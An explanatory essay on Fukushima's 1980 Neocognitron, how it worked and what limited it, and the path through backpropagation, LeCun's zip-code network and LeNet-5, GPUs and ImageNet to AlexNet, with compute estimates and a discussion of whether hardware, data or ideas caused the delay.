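# Fukushima's Neocognitron and the decades between an AI idea and the computers to run it

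## The Neocognitron: how it worked and what limited it in 1980

The Neocognitron is an artificial neural network that recognises simple shapes, such as digits, wherever they appear in an image. Kunihiko Fukushima designed it as an engineer in the research laboratories of NHK, Japan's public broadcaster. *Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) describes a stack of layers that alternate between detecting small features and tolerating small shifts in their position. Convolutional networks, the family of programs behind most later computer vision, have the same basic layout. They became dominant only in 2012, after the success of a network called AlexNet. People still argue about this case because a good design existed for three decades without taking over.

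A neural network consists of many simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each unit takes numbers from other units, multiplies each one by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the products and passes on a result that depends on the total. Training changes the weights until the network does something useful. In a network for images, the first units hold the brightness of each point, and later units respond to patterns in the values of earlier ones.

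A unit whose weights detect a corner at the top left of an image will not react to the same corner at the bottom right. Weight sharing deals with this by using one set of weights for a whole grid of units, each connected to a different patch of the image, so the network can detect a feature anywhere in the image after learning it in one place.

Researchers measure the calculation needed to run and train such networks in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. Multiplying an input by its weight and adding the product to a running total takes two FLOP. A project's compute is the amount of calculation it uses or has available. A working system needs compute, an architecture (the arrangement of units and connections), a training method and training data. In 1980 Fukushima had an architecture that has lasted, a training method that most of the field later replaced, a handful of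 digit patterns to train on, and a computer without enough memory for the next experiment.

### Why a broadcaster studied vision

Fukushima joined NHK in 1958 and first worked on compressing television signals. *Television and the Origins of Visual Pattern Recognition AI in Japan* (Hsiung, 2024) traces his path from there to the Neocognitron. His 1966 doctoral thesis concluded that television pictures contain too little statistical repetition for ordinary compression to reduce the data much. It also argued that the true receiver of a broadcast was the viewer's eye and brain, so engineers could in principle discard whatever these ignore, but nobody yet knew enough about vision to say what that was. NHK had opened a basic research laboratory in 1965, and Fukushima joined its group on sight and hearing, where engineers worked alongside neurophysiologists and psychologists, according to the Franklin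 Institute's *Kunihiko Fukushima* (2021).

Hsiung gives much of the credit to a "television eye camera", an NHK device for tracking where viewers look, which showed that their gaze kept returning to corners and edges. That may well have drawn Fukushima to the problem. The 1980 paper, however, cites none of the eye-camera work and draws mainly on physiology, especially David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's studies of the visual cortex. In the hierarchy Hubel and Wiesel proposed, "simple" cells respond to a feature such as an edge in one place, and feed "complex" cells, whose response depends less on where the feature falls. Further stages respond to more complicated features over wider areas. Fukushima extended this hierarchy upwards to hypothetical cells that respond to one whole shape regardless of its position. He knew that some experimental data already contradicted the original hierarchy.

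The Neocognitron's stated purpose was to understand the brain by building something that could do what it does. It also had an engineering purpose, because most existing machines for reading printed characters needed each character moved to a standard position first, which is hard when the image is noisy or distorted.

Fukushima's earlier network, the cognitron of 1975, had the same weakness, which he designed the Neocognitron to correct. The cognitron had several layers and learned without supervision, but it treated a pattern in a new position as a new pattern.

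### From image to answer

The version Fukushima simulated had seven layers. The first was a 16 by 16 grid of input points, representing the light-sensitive cells of the eye. Three pairs followed, each made up of a layer of S-cells (named after Hubel and Wiesel's simple cells) and a layer of C-cells (named after their complex cells).

An S-cell detects a learned local feature. It receives signals from a 5 by 5 patch of the layer below, and its output, with the index for the stage left out, is

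$$u_S = r\,\varphi\!\left[\frac{1+E}{1+\frac{2r}{1+r}\,b\,V}-1\right]$$

where

$$E=\sum_{k}\sum_{\nu} a(k,\nu)\,u(k,n+\nu), \qquad V=\sqrt{\sum_{k}\sum_{\nu} c(\nu)\,u(k,n+\nu)^2}.$$

Here $n$ is the cell's position, $\nu$ runs over the points of the patch, $k$ runs over the feature maps in the layer below, and $u$ is the output of a cell there. The function $\varphi$ leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The excitation $E$ is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its learned weight $a$. $V$ comes from a companion inhibitory cell, which measures the patch's overall activity using fixed weights $c$ that fall off with distance from the centre. The S-cell has a single learned weight $b$ for this inhibition, and the constant $r$ sets how selective the S-cell is.

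The division is there because $E$ alone is a poor detector. A patch full of ink would excite almost any S-cell. Dividing by a term that grows with total activity means that the cell responds to the arrangement of the signals more than to their strength. Once training has made both terms large compared with 1, the formula for a cell that has learned one feature reduces to

$$u_S \approx \frac{\varphi[s-\theta]}{1-\theta}, \qquad \theta=\frac{r}{1+r},$$

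where $s$ is the similarity between the current input and the learned feature, equal to 1 for a perfect match. Fukushima (2013), in *Artificial vision by multi-layered neural networks*, writes the response in this form, with $\theta$ as a threshold. The 1980 settings were $r = 4.0$ in the first stage and 1.5 in the other two, which puts the thresholds at 0.8 and 0.6. The first stage was therefore the pickiest. A higher threshold separates similar shapes better and copes worse with distorted ones, and Fukushima described the choice of $r$ as a compromise between the two.

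Each layer of S-cells contained 24 cell-planes. A cell-plane is a grid of cells that share all their weights and differ only in which patch of the input they receive. One plane might respond to a peak like the top of an "A", and its most active cell would show where the peak was in the image.

C-cells make the network tolerant of small shifts in position. Each one receives signals through fixed weights from a small area of a single S-plane, and responds strongly if at least one S-cell in that area is active. If the shape moves slightly, a neighbouring S-cell becomes active instead and the C-cell still responds. A net input $x$ above zero produces an output of $x/(0.5+x)$, which levels off as $x$ grows, so a second active S-cell adds less than the first. The effect resembles blurring the network's feature maps rather than the image itself.

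From the second stage on, an S-cell receives a 5 by 5 patch from each of the 24 C-planes below it, or 600 inputs, so it can respond to combinations of features. In Fukushima's example, the letter "A", one second-stage cell responds when its patch contains a peak at the top and the two junctions of the crossbar at the sides, in roughly the right arrangement. Inhibition stops it from responding if the patch also contains features that do not belong, such as loose line-ends. The grids shrink from 16 by 16 cells in the first S-layer to 10, 8, 6 and then 2 cells a side, while each cell's receptive field (the part of the image that can affect it) grows. In the last layer, each plane has just one C-cell, whose receptive field is the entire image. The network's answer is whichever of these 24 cells responds.

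In his encyclopedia article *Neocognitron*, Fukushima (2007) explains that the design absorbs shifts in three stages because a single C-layer tolerant enough to absorb any shift would also accept a jumble of parts. The peak and junctions of an "A" would count as an "A" even in the wrong places. Allowing a little movement at each stage keeps the parts in order while the whole shape moves or bends.

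### Learning without labels

Only the weights into S-cells change during training. The excitatory weights start at small, non-random positive values that give each plane a slight preference for lines at a particular angle, and the inhibitory weights start at zero. The trainer then repeatedly shows patterns to the input layer, without labels.

At each showing, every S-layer holds a competition. The layer divides into overlapping columns, each made up of the cells from all 24 planes that have receptive fields in about the same place. The most active cell in each column becomes a candidate. If one plane has several candidates, only the most active of them goes forward, so each plane has at most one representative, and many planes have none. For a representative at position $\hat n$ the weights grow by

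$$\Delta a(k,\nu)=q\,c(\nu)\,u(k,\hat n+\nu), \qquad \Delta b=\tfrac{q}{2}\,V(\hat n),$$

with $q$ setting the speed. Each excitatory weight thus rises in proportion to the signal that was arriving through it, and the cell's weights turn into a template of what it has just received. Every other cell in the plane then copies the change exactly. Planes without a representative stay as they were, ready for some other feature. A cell that has learned one feature usually stops responding to others, so different planes come to specialise.

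Fukushima later compared the representative to the seed in a growing crystal. He recalled in Asian Scientist's *The Maverick Who Gave Machines The Gift Of Sight* (2021) that the idea came from experiments on regrowing nerves. When researchers cut the connections between the retina and the optic tectum, a visual centre of the brain, the nerves grew back in an orderly map, even if half of the tectum was gone. This is weak evidence that real brains copy weights across a whole sheet of cells, and Fukushima admitted in 1980 that nobody knew whether they do, or how.

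The Neocognitron's learning rule uses no labels and no error signal. Each layer strengthens the connections that carry active inputs to its most active cells. If a first-stage feature is useless for telling a "3" from a "2", no signal comes back from later layers to correct it. Backpropagation, the method later used to train convolutional networks, provides that signal.

### The 1980 experiments

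In the main experiment Fukushima trained the network on the digits 0 to 4, showing each one 20 times in randomly shifted positions. By the end each digit produced a response from just one of the 24 final cells, and no final cell responded to more than one digit. Shifting a digit did not change the result. The network also recognized digits that were stretched, bent, incomplete or speckled with noise. In a second experiment it learned to tell apart the letters X, Y, T and Z, which share strokes.

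Fukushima showed a selection of distorted digits that the network had recognised, but gave no error rate on a large set of unseen examples, so we can't tell how well it would have recognised digits written by many different people.

The third experiment matters most for the later argument. Fukushima raised the number of digits to ten, and the network could still learn them, but only if the parameters were properly adjusted and the patterns "skillfully presented". A small change in either had a critical effect on the result. Fukushima thought 24 planes in each layer were too few for ten patterns, and presumed that a larger network would learn them steadily. He had not tested this "because of the lack of memory capacity of our computer".

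Fukushima himself describes a hardware limit in the paper. He only presumed that more planes would cure the fragility, though, and his later work points partly to a different cause. In the 2013 review he reports that a different competitive rule, which deletes redundant cells as well as strengthening the winning cell, gives robust recognition with a *smaller* network than the original rule needed, so some of the trouble in 1980 probably came from how the network used its planes.

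### How much computing it took

The layer sizes that Fukushima published are enough to work out the arithmetic. Each connection into a cell costs one multiplication and one addition.

| Layer | Cells | Inputs per cell | Multiply-adds per showing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First S-layer | 16 × 16 × 24 | 25 | 153,600 |
| First C-layer | 10 × 10 × 24 | 25 | 60,000 |
| Second S-layer | 8 × 8 × 24 | 600 | 921,600 |
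| Second C-layer | 6 × 6 × 24 | 25 | 21,600 |
| Third S-layer | 2 × 2 × 24 | 600 | 57,600 |
| Third C-layer | 24 | 4 | 96 |
| Total | | | 1,214,496 |

Each showing took about 2.4 million FLOP, so the 100 showings of the main experiment took about 2.4 × 10⁸. Adding the inhibitory cells brings the total to roughly 2.7 × 10⁸. The weight changes add very little, because each plane needs only one set. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the compute used for notable AI systems, also lists 2.7 × 10⁸ for the Neocognitron. It lists 5.2 × 10⁶ for the 1975 cognitron, about fifty times less.

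Memory is harder to assess, because Fukushima said only that the simulation ran on "a digital computer". Weight sharing kept the demand low. The S-cells have about 1.13 million incoming excitatory connections but only 29,400 distinct weights. Those weights and the outputs of the 11,320 excitatory cells come to about 41,000 numbers, or around 160 kilobytes at four bytes each. Doubling the planes to 48 would have doubled the cells but roughly quadrupled the weights, because in the later stages every plane connects to every plane below it. The memory needed would have risen to about 550 kilobytes, and the arithmetic per showing would have increased by a factor of 3.6.

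Within three years, Fukushima, Miyake and Ito (1983), in *Neocognitron*, simulated a larger, nine-layer version on a PDP-11/34 minicomputer and trained it to recognise handwritten Arabic numerals, even considerably deformed ones. (The Franklin Institute credits the original network with reading handwritten digits from zero to nine, which fits this version better than the main experiment of 1980.) The team also changed the training, using "learning with a teacher" to set the weights, though not yet backpropagation. Because both size and training changed at once, the result does not show which had kept the earlier network from learning ten digits reliably.

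Fukushima's later recollections do not settle the question either. In the 2021 interview with Asian Scientist, he said "I was more interested in the brain" than in machine learning, and remembered the AI of the 1980s as "only a minor technique". He did not complain in the interview about the computers of the period. The 1980 remark is still the clearest evidence on that point, and it concerns memory rather than speed.

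## From the Neocognitron to AlexNet: what was added

By 1983 Fukushima's group had a Neocognitron that could read handwritten numerals, but a person had to choose what each layer should learn. Researchers who took up the design kept its local connections, shared weights and gradual tolerance of small shifts, but had replaced its learning rule by the end of the 1980s. Large collections of labelled images, and hardware fast enough to train networks on them, became available twenty years later.

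### Backpropagation

Backpropagation uses a labelled example to work out, for every weight in a network, whether increasing that weight would make the answer better or worse. In a network with one input $x$, one hidden unit $h=w_1x$ and one output $y=w_2h$, the values $x=2$, $w_1=0.5$ and $w_2=0.4$ give $h=1$ and $y=0.4$. If the correct output $t$, given by the label, is 1, the error $E=\tfrac12(y-t)^2$ is 0.18.

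The calculation now runs backwards from the output, and each step reuses the one before:

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial y}=y-t=-0.6, \qquad \frac{\partial E}{\partial w_2}=-0.6\times h=-0.6$$

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial h}=-0.6\times w_2=-0.24, \qquad \frac{\partial E}{\partial w_1}=-0.24\times x=-0.48$$

These numbers are gradients, the rates at which the error changes as each quantity rises. Both weights have negative gradients, so increasing either reduces the error. If each weight moves by a tenth of its gradient, $w_1$ rises to 0.548 and $w_2$ to 0.46. The output rises to about 0.50, and the error falls to about 0.12.

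Fukushima's rule would also have increased $w_1$ if the hidden unit had won its competition, because a strong signal was arriving through that connection. But it would have made the same change if the correct output had been 0, whereas backpropagation would have produced gradients of 0.32 and 0.4 and reduced both weights.

The two methods also update shared weights differently. The Neocognitron copies the winning cell's change to the other cells in its plane. With backpropagation, the program computes a gradient for every connection as if the weights were separate, then adds up the gradients of all the connections that share a weight. Every position in the image therefore influences how the feature detector changes.

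This method needs more computation. The backward calculation takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward one, so training on an example takes about three times as much as classifying it. The computer also has to store each unit's output until the backward calculation reaches it, and people have to label the images.

David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized backpropagation in 1986. As LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) point out in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, control theorists had described the basic idea in the early 1960s, but few people saw its value for machine learning. Many also worried that such methods would get stuck in poor solutions, but this problem turned out to matter little in practice. LeCun's team excuses Fukushima because no such training procedure "was available then", which is fair as a description of his field,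 although the mathematics existed.

### The zip-code network of 1989

In 1989, LeCun, Boser and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories used backpropagation to train a convolutional network on handwritten digits from real US mail (*Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*). They had 7,291 images for training and 2,007 for testing, each 16 by 16 pixels, the same size as the Neocognitron's input. Training took 23 passes through the training images and three days on a Sun-4/260 workstation. The network misread 5.0% of the test digits.

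The 1989 network was smaller than Fukushima's. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who rebuilt it in 2022, counted 9,760 adjustable weights and about 64,000 multiply-adds per image. The Neocognitron of 1980 had three times as many weights and did about 19 times as much arithmetic per image. Most of the extra work in 1989 came from showing the network labelled digits 167,693 times, compared with 100 presentations in Fukushima's main experiment. The 1989 network's weights, gradients and unit outputs come to little more than 20,000 numbers, about half of what the 1980 simulation had to hold. Memory for the network itself was therefore no obstacle to this step, although the images would have needed separate storage.

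The first 1989 network had no separate C-cells. Its feature detectors moved across the image two points at a time, which shrank the maps directly. Le Cun, Boser and colleagues described a second network from the same year in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*. In this one, each feature layer was followed by a layer that averaged blocks of 2 by 2 units. They called this arrangement "reminiscent of the Neocognitron" and gave backpropagation as the notable difference.

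The second network had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 independent weights, because the team had pruned an earlier design with four times as many. Its training set included 2,549 printed digits as well as the handwritten ones, and 30 passes again took about three days. The overall test error was 3.4%, but every mistake was on a handwritten digit, so the error rate on those was about 4.6%, only slightly better than the first network's. About half the mistakes came from faulty separation of neighbouring digits and another quarter from wrong labels, so a better network could have fixed relatively few of them.

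These networks had an easier task than Fukushima's in one respect, because postal contractors had already found the zip code and separated its digits, and the researchers then scaled each digit to a standard size. But the digits came from many writers, and the researchers measured the error on images outside the training set, which Fukushima had not done in 1980.

Others were doing similar work. Alex Waibel applied backpropagation in 1987 to a speech network that shared its weights across time, and Wei Zhang in Japan trained a simplified Neocognitron to recognise letters in 1988. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams had also described weight sharing in 1986, as LeCun's group acknowledged. Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose laboratory appears below, has argued for years that the usual account gives LeCun and Hinton too much credit and these predecessors too little. He has a good case on the dates, since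 both Waibel and Zhang came before the zip-code paper, but LeCun's group has the better claim to making the combination work on a large collection of real images.

### Reading cheques

Even in 1989, running a trained network took little computing power. On a signal-processing board inside a personal computer, the second zip-code network classified more than 30 prepared digits a second. The group then built larger versions, ending with LeNet-5, which had about 60,000 weights and 345,308 connections. LeNet-5 misread 0.95% of the test digits in MNIST, a collection with 60,000 training images that became a standard benchmark. When its training included artificially distorted copies, it misread 0.8%.

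LeNet-5 became the character reader in a system that read the amounts on bank cheques. Other parts found the amount, cut it into possible characters and chose the most plausible reading. Banks considered such a machine worth buying if it could read half of all cheques with fewer than 1% errors and pass the rest to a person. On a test of 646 printed business cheques, the system read 82% correctly, got 1% wrong and rejected 17%. Its predecessor had read 68% correctly with the same error rate.

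Banks began using it in June 1996. LeCun and colleagues say in some passages that it read millions of cheques per day and in another that it read millions per month, so the exact scale is unclear. The journalist Cade Metz, quoted in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, wrote that at one point it read more than a tenth of all cheques deposited in the United States. Convolutional networks were therefore in commercial use at least sixteen years before AlexNet.

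Convolutional networks did not take over the rest of computer vision, partly because other methods were about as accurate on small images. The main rival was the support vector machine, which separates classes with a boundary placed as far as possible from the nearest examples. The best one in the 1998 comparison also reached a 0.8% error rate on MNIST, without any built-in assumption that its inputs formed an image. LeNet-5's advantage was speed, since an ordinary support vector machine needed about 14 million multiply-adds to read a digit, roughly 35 times as many as LeNet-5. On larger and more complicated pictures, where built-in assumptions about image structure should have mattered more, the networks of the 1990s did badly, and many researchers moved on.

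### Graphics chips

GPUs suit convolutional networks because thousands of units apply the same weights to different patches of an image, and a GPU can do these calculations in parallel. In 2006, Kumar Chellapilla and colleagues at Microsoft ran a convolutional network for document processing on a GPU, where it ran three to four times faster than on an ordinary processor. They had to express the calculations as graphics operations. Later that year, the chip maker Nvidia announced CUDA, a platform for running general programs on its GPUs. By 2009, Hinton's group was using CUDA to train a network for speech recognition.

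The strongest early results in vision came from IDSIA, the Swiss institute where Schmidhuber led a group. In 2010 Dan Cireșan and colleagues there trained an ordinary network, without convolution, on a GPU and brought the MNIST error down to 0.35%. They then turned to convolutional networks, which ran 10 to 60 times faster on a GPU than on a conventional processor. In 2011 their networks won contests in reading handwritten Chinese characters and recognising German traffic signs. They identified 99.46% of the traffic-sign images correctly, while people averaged 98.84%.

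IDSIA's networks still used the same type of unit as LeCun's and had no dropout, which AlexNet later relied on. But they classified small images, in categories whose examples look much alike. Traffic signs, for example, follow official designs, whereas a dog in a photograph may be lying partly hidden behind a sofa.

### ImageNet

Fei-Fei Li, then a computer scientist at Princeton, started the ImageNet project in 2007 to collect pictures of every kind of object that people commonly encounter. Her previous collection had about 9,000 images in 101 categories. ImageNet would have 14 million in nearly 22,000. Li and her student Jia Deng calculated that Princeton undergraduates would need more than 18 years to select and label the pictures. Amazon Mechanical Turk, a service that pays people to do small tasks online, cut that to two years, with three people checking each image. A collection like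 this was hardly possible in LeCun's time at Bell Labs, because Li's team found both the pictures and the workers on the internet.

Li's paper got only a poster presentation at a 2009 conference. Her team then set up an annual contest using a smaller set of 1.4 million images in 1,000 categories. Support vector machines won in 2010 and 2011, but the 2011 winner barely improved on the 2010 result. According to Understanding AI, Li began to wonder whether the collection was too much for the algorithms of the day.

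### AlexNet

In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) reported a network with five convolutional layers, three fully connected layers and about 60 million weights. They trained it on 1.2 million ImageNet pictures for five to six days, using two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards. In that year's ImageNet contest, the correct label was missing from their entry's five best guesses for 15.3% of the pictures (the top-5 error), compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

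The winning figure came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of them pre-trained on all of ImageNet. A single network had an error rate of 18.2%, which would still have won by eight percentage points.

AlexNet used Fukushima's general layout, and some of its details were closer to the Neocognitron than those of LeCun's networks. Some of its convolutional layers were followed by max-pooling, in which a unit passes on the largest value from a small area of a feature map. This is closer to what a C-cell does than the averaging in LeCun's pooling layers. AlexNet also divided each unit's output by a term that grew with the activity of neighbouring feature maps, which resembles the inhibition in an S-cell.

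AlexNet also brought back the function $\varphi$ from Fukushima's S-cells, in the form of the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Fukushima used the function simply to keep a cell's activity from going negative, but in networks trained with backpropagation it also saves a great deal of training time. LeCun's networks used an S-shaped curve, and where that curve flattens out at either end, the gradient almost vanishes and learning slows down. In a test on a smaller set of images, Krizhevsky's team found that a network with ReLUs reached a 25% training error six times faster than the same network with S-shaped units.

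Dropout reduced overfitting, in which a network does well on its training images but not on new ones. A network with 60 million weights can partly memorise 1.2 million pictures. For each training example, dropout switches off half the units, chosen at random, in the first two fully connected layers, so that no unit can depend too heavily on particular others. The team reported substantial overfitting without dropout, which required about twice as many training steps. Training on shifted, mirrored and recoloured copies of the pictures also reduced overfitting.

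Krizhevsky's team wrote that the size of their network was limited mainly by the memory of current GPUs and by how long they were willing to train it. Each card had 3 gigabytes of memory, so they split the network across two. Fukushima had made a similar complaint in 1980, but Krizhevsky's team also had evidence that size helped. When they removed any one of the middle layers, the error rate of the network's top guess rose by about two percentage points.

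### What each step cost in compute

Epoch AI gives these estimates of the arithmetic used in training. NORB, in the fourth row, is a collection of photographs of toys taken from different angles and in different light.

| Network | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Hardware and training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neocognitron | 1980 | 2.7 × 10⁸ | One computer, time unknown |
| Zip-code network | 1989 | 1.5 × 10¹² | Sun-4/260 workstation, 3 days |
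| LeNet-5 | 1998 | 2.8 × 10¹² | One 200 MHz processor, 2–3 days |
| IDSIA's NORB network | 2011 | 2.6 × 10¹⁶ | 4 GPUs |
| AlexNet | 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 2 GPUs, 5–6 days |

The figure for 1989 is almost certainly too high. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues give a formula for counting operations: two FLOP for each connection, times three to include the backward calculation, times the number of examples shown. For the zip-code network this gives

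$$64{,}000\times 2\times 3\times 167{,}693\approx 6.4\times 10^{10},$$

about 23 times less than Epoch's estimate. The network made 23 passes through its training images, and the 167,693 presentations already include them, so the likeliest explanation is that the higher figure counts the passes twice. For the group's second network of 1989 the same formula gives 1.7 × 10¹¹, very close to the 1.8 × 10¹¹ that Epoch lists.

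A remark in the 1998 paper also supports the lower number. LeCun and colleagues wrote that a network as complex as LeNet-5 would have needed several weeks of training in 1989, and more data than they had. LeNet-5's test error levelled off after about ten passes through the training data. If the Sun workstation did 6.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP in three days, ten passes would have taken it around eight weeks. At the speed implied by Epoch's figure, they would have taken less than three days, and training time would not have ruled the network out.

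Estimates can differ without anyone making a mistake. The other common method multiplies the training time by the number of processors, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they actually reach, called the utilisation rate. At peak speed, AlexNet's two cards would have done about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in five and a half days, so Epoch's figure implies a utilisation rate of roughly 31%. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30 to 50% as typical for large training runs, and someone who assumed 50% would get a total about 1.6 times Epoch's. Some researchers also count a multiplication and an addition as one operation, which halves the result. Epoch AI labels its entries as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 30, depending on how much the original publication disclosed.

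With the lower figure for 1989, training compute rose about 240-fold from the Neocognitron to the zip-code network and another 44-fold by LeNet-5. It then rose about 170,000-fold from LeNet-5 to AlexNet. Training runs took a few days throughout, so nearly all of the last increase came from faster hardware and better use of it.

Training compute did not grow steadily. In 2004, LeCun's group at New York University trained a convolutional network on the NORB image collection using 9.7 × 10¹¹ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. That was less than LeNet-5 had used six years earlier, although computers had become much faster. IDSIA's 2011 network used about 27,000 times as much compute as the 2004 network on the same collection.

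AlexNet's total training compute was also not exceptional for its time. Epoch lists another IDSIA network from 2012, which traced cell membranes in images of brain tissue, at 4.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and a Google language model from 2007 at 7.7 × 10¹⁷. Google used 400 processors for that model, while Krizhevsky's team trained AlexNet on two graphics cards made for video games.

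## Was the delay due to compute, data or missing ideas?

Krizhevsky's team had graphics cards that could run general programs, a million labelled photographs, and dropout to control overfitting. All three had appeared in the previous six years or so. Because they came so close together, it is easy to credit any one of them with ending the delay. Some writers credit the hardware and others ImageNet. Others think the main shortage was of people who knew what to build.

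### Hardware

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals. The section "The Lost Decades" applies this to neural networks. Fukushima's design, backpropagation and LeCun's combination of the two all existed by 1989, but deep networks took decades more to win wide acceptance. Hooker attributes the delay largely to the CPU, the general-purpose processor in ordinary computers. A CPU of that period handled one instruction at a time and fetched numbers from memory through a single channel. Neural networks mostly multiply large grids of numbers, so that channel became the bottleneck.

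Researchers knew by the early 1980s that neural networks would benefit from parallel machines. Several groups built special chips for these networks in the following years, but each redesign was expensive, the projects shared no software, and no consumer market funded the work as video games did for GPUs.

Hooker goes too far, though, in writing that it was impossible to train networks with multiple layers on CPUs. LeCun's group did so in 1989. In one of the essay's own examples, CPUs could do the job, but it took many more processors. Google researchers used 16,000 CPU cores in 2012 to train a network that could recognise cats, and a year later another team did the same with four GPUs and two CPU cores. A GPU would not have helped with the 1989 network. When Karpathy tried his reconstruction of it on an Nvidia A100, a powerful modern GPU, it trained more slowly than on his laptop's CPU,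 because the network was too small to use the GPU's full capacity. The hardware argument therefore applies to networks much larger than LeCun's first ones.

Danny Hillis had tried to build a suitable machine, co-founding Thinking Machines in 1983 to make the Connection Machine, a computer with a very large number of simple processors. In a 2016 interview with Web of Stories, he recalled that people used it for neural networks, but that it was "thousands of times too slow" to make them work. He then said he had been off by a factor of a thousand, "maybe a million". His estimate is rough, but he had the parallel hardware and wanted the idea to succeed.

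Karpathy spreads the credit more widely. In *Nature of progress in Deep Learning* (Karpathy, 2022), he argues that LeCun would have found AlexNet's architecture and training method very familiar in 1989, so most of the credit belongs to the thousands of engineers who made chips faster and hard drives bigger. He also credits the people behind CUDA, Google's image search and Mechanical Turk, and describes the contribution of Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton as the "final assembly". He could not think of any single change that would have brought AlexNet forward by ten years. Half of his list concerns data, although people often cite him to argue that compute caused the delay.

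### AlexNet on older machines

The Sun workstation that trained the zip-code network in three days gives a rough measure of how far away AlexNet was. With Epoch AI's figure for the 1989 run, the same machine would have needed

$$\frac{4.7\times10^{17}}{1.5\times10^{12}}\times 3\text{ days}\approx 940{,}000\text{ days},$$

or about 2,600 years. With the lower count of 6.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, which fits the other evidence better, it would have needed about 60,000 years.

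Better methods would have reduced the computation needed. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, trained later networks on ImageNet and recorded how much arithmetic each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. EfficientNet-b0, a 2019 design, needed the least, 44 times less than AlexNet. It did half as much arithmetic per image and reached the target after four passes through the training images, compared with AlexNet's 90.

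The 44-fold figure depends on how Hernandez and Brown measured it. Their AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 passes, and stopping there would have reduced the gain to 30-fold. But the comparison starts with AlexNet, so it leaves out whatever AlexNet had gained over earlier methods. Hernandez and Brown think 44 therefore underestimates progress in the field.

Dividing AlexNet's compute by 44 leaves about 10¹⁶ FLOP, which is still between 7,000 and 170,000 times the 1989 run. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* estimates a faster rate of improvement on ImageNet, equivalent to doubling the available compute every nine months, or about 650-fold over seven years. Even with that gain, LeCun's Sun workstation would have needed between four and ninety years of training to match AlexNet's result, so no plausible improvement in method would have put that result within reach.

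Much faster computers did exist. The TOP500 list has ranked the world's supercomputers since 1993 by how fast they solve a large system of equations. The first to top the list was a CM-5 at Los Alamos, a later Connection Machine from Hillis's company. In 1997 ASCI Red, at Sandia National Laboratories, took first place and passed a trillion operations per second. The table shows AlexNet's arithmetic divided by each machine's speed.

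| Machine | FLOP per second | AlexNet as trained in 2012 | Same accuracy with 2019 methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun-4/260, 1989 (lower count) | 2.5 × 10⁵ | 60,000 years | 1,400 years |
| Sun-4/260, 1989 (Epoch's count) | 5.8 × 10⁶ | 2,600 years | 58 years |
| LeNet-5's processor, 1998 | 1.3 × 10⁷ | 1,150 years | 26 years |
| CM-5, 1993 | 6.0 × 10¹⁰ | 3 months | 2 days |
| ASCI Red, 1997 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 5 days | 3 hours |
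| AlexNet's two graphics cards, 2012 | 9.9 × 10¹¹ | 5–6 days | 3 hours |

The supercomputer times are underestimates. Training would have run slower than the listed speeds because thousands of processors would have had to exchange weight changes after every small batch of images. A research team also needs many runs, most of which fail. Even so, by 1997 at least one computer could have trained AlexNet in weeks at most.

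That computer belonged to a nuclear weapons laboratory, which used it for other work. Convolutional networks had no clear lead over their rivals at the time, so nobody had a strong case for borrowing the fastest computer in the world to try them on photographs. By 2012 a graduate student could get the same speed from two cheap graphics cards made for video games, and could test the idea without first persuading anyone that it would work.

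### Data

A researcher with access to ASCI Red in 1997 would have had no ImageNet to train on. In Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*, Alexander Wissner-Gross argues that a lack of datasets explains most of the delay in AI. He lists six well-known successes, from speech recognition in 1994 to Atari games in 2015. On average, the main algorithm was about 18 years old and the main dataset less than three. His example from vision is GoogLeNet, a convolutional network that came close to human performance on ImageNet in 2014. He dates its algorithm to 25 years earlier and its dataset to four years earlier. Counting from the Neocognitron would make the algorithm 34 years old.

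The pattern is real but is weak evidence that data was the constraint. Wissner-Gross looked only at successes, not at datasets that led to little. Researchers also tend to use the newest data they can get, just as they use the newest computers. AlexNet's graphics cards had been on sale for less than two years, so the same method would show that hardware had been the constraint, and by a wider margin.

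The ImageNet contest is a better test. Its images made AlexNet's result possible, but without a large convolutional network to train on them, the first two contests brought no similar improvement.

Jack Morris makes a broader version of the argument in Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI*, attributing each of the four big breakthroughs in language models to a new source of data. His explanation leaves out that learning from a larger dataset, such as ImageNet, also takes more computation, as Karpathy's reconstruction of the 1989 network shows.

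### The 1989 network with modern methods

The original zip-code images appear to be lost, so Karpathy used MNIST digits shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels, with the same numbers of training and test images. His copy of the network got 82 of the 2,007 test digits wrong, compared with 102 in the original paper. He then added methods that researchers had developed since then but kept the network about the same size.

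A modern way of measuring the error made the test result slightly worse, at 87 mistakes. A modern procedure for adjusting the weights then reduced the mistakes to 72, training on slightly shifted copies of the images reduced them to 43, and adding dropout and ReLUs reduced them to 32. By then the network needed 80 passes through the training images instead of 23, which would have taken roughly eleven days on the Sun instead of three.

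Karpathy also tried the old methods with about seven times as many images and got 54 mistakes. With both modern methods and the extra images, he got 24.

Better methods thus helped more than extra data, and their extra training time would have been bearable in 1989. The extra data would have been harder to use. Karpathy ran 100 passes through 50,000 images, 30 times as many presentations as in the original run, which would have taken about three months on the Sun workstation. Fewer passes might have been enough, but even this modest increase in data would probably have required a faster computer and people to label the images.

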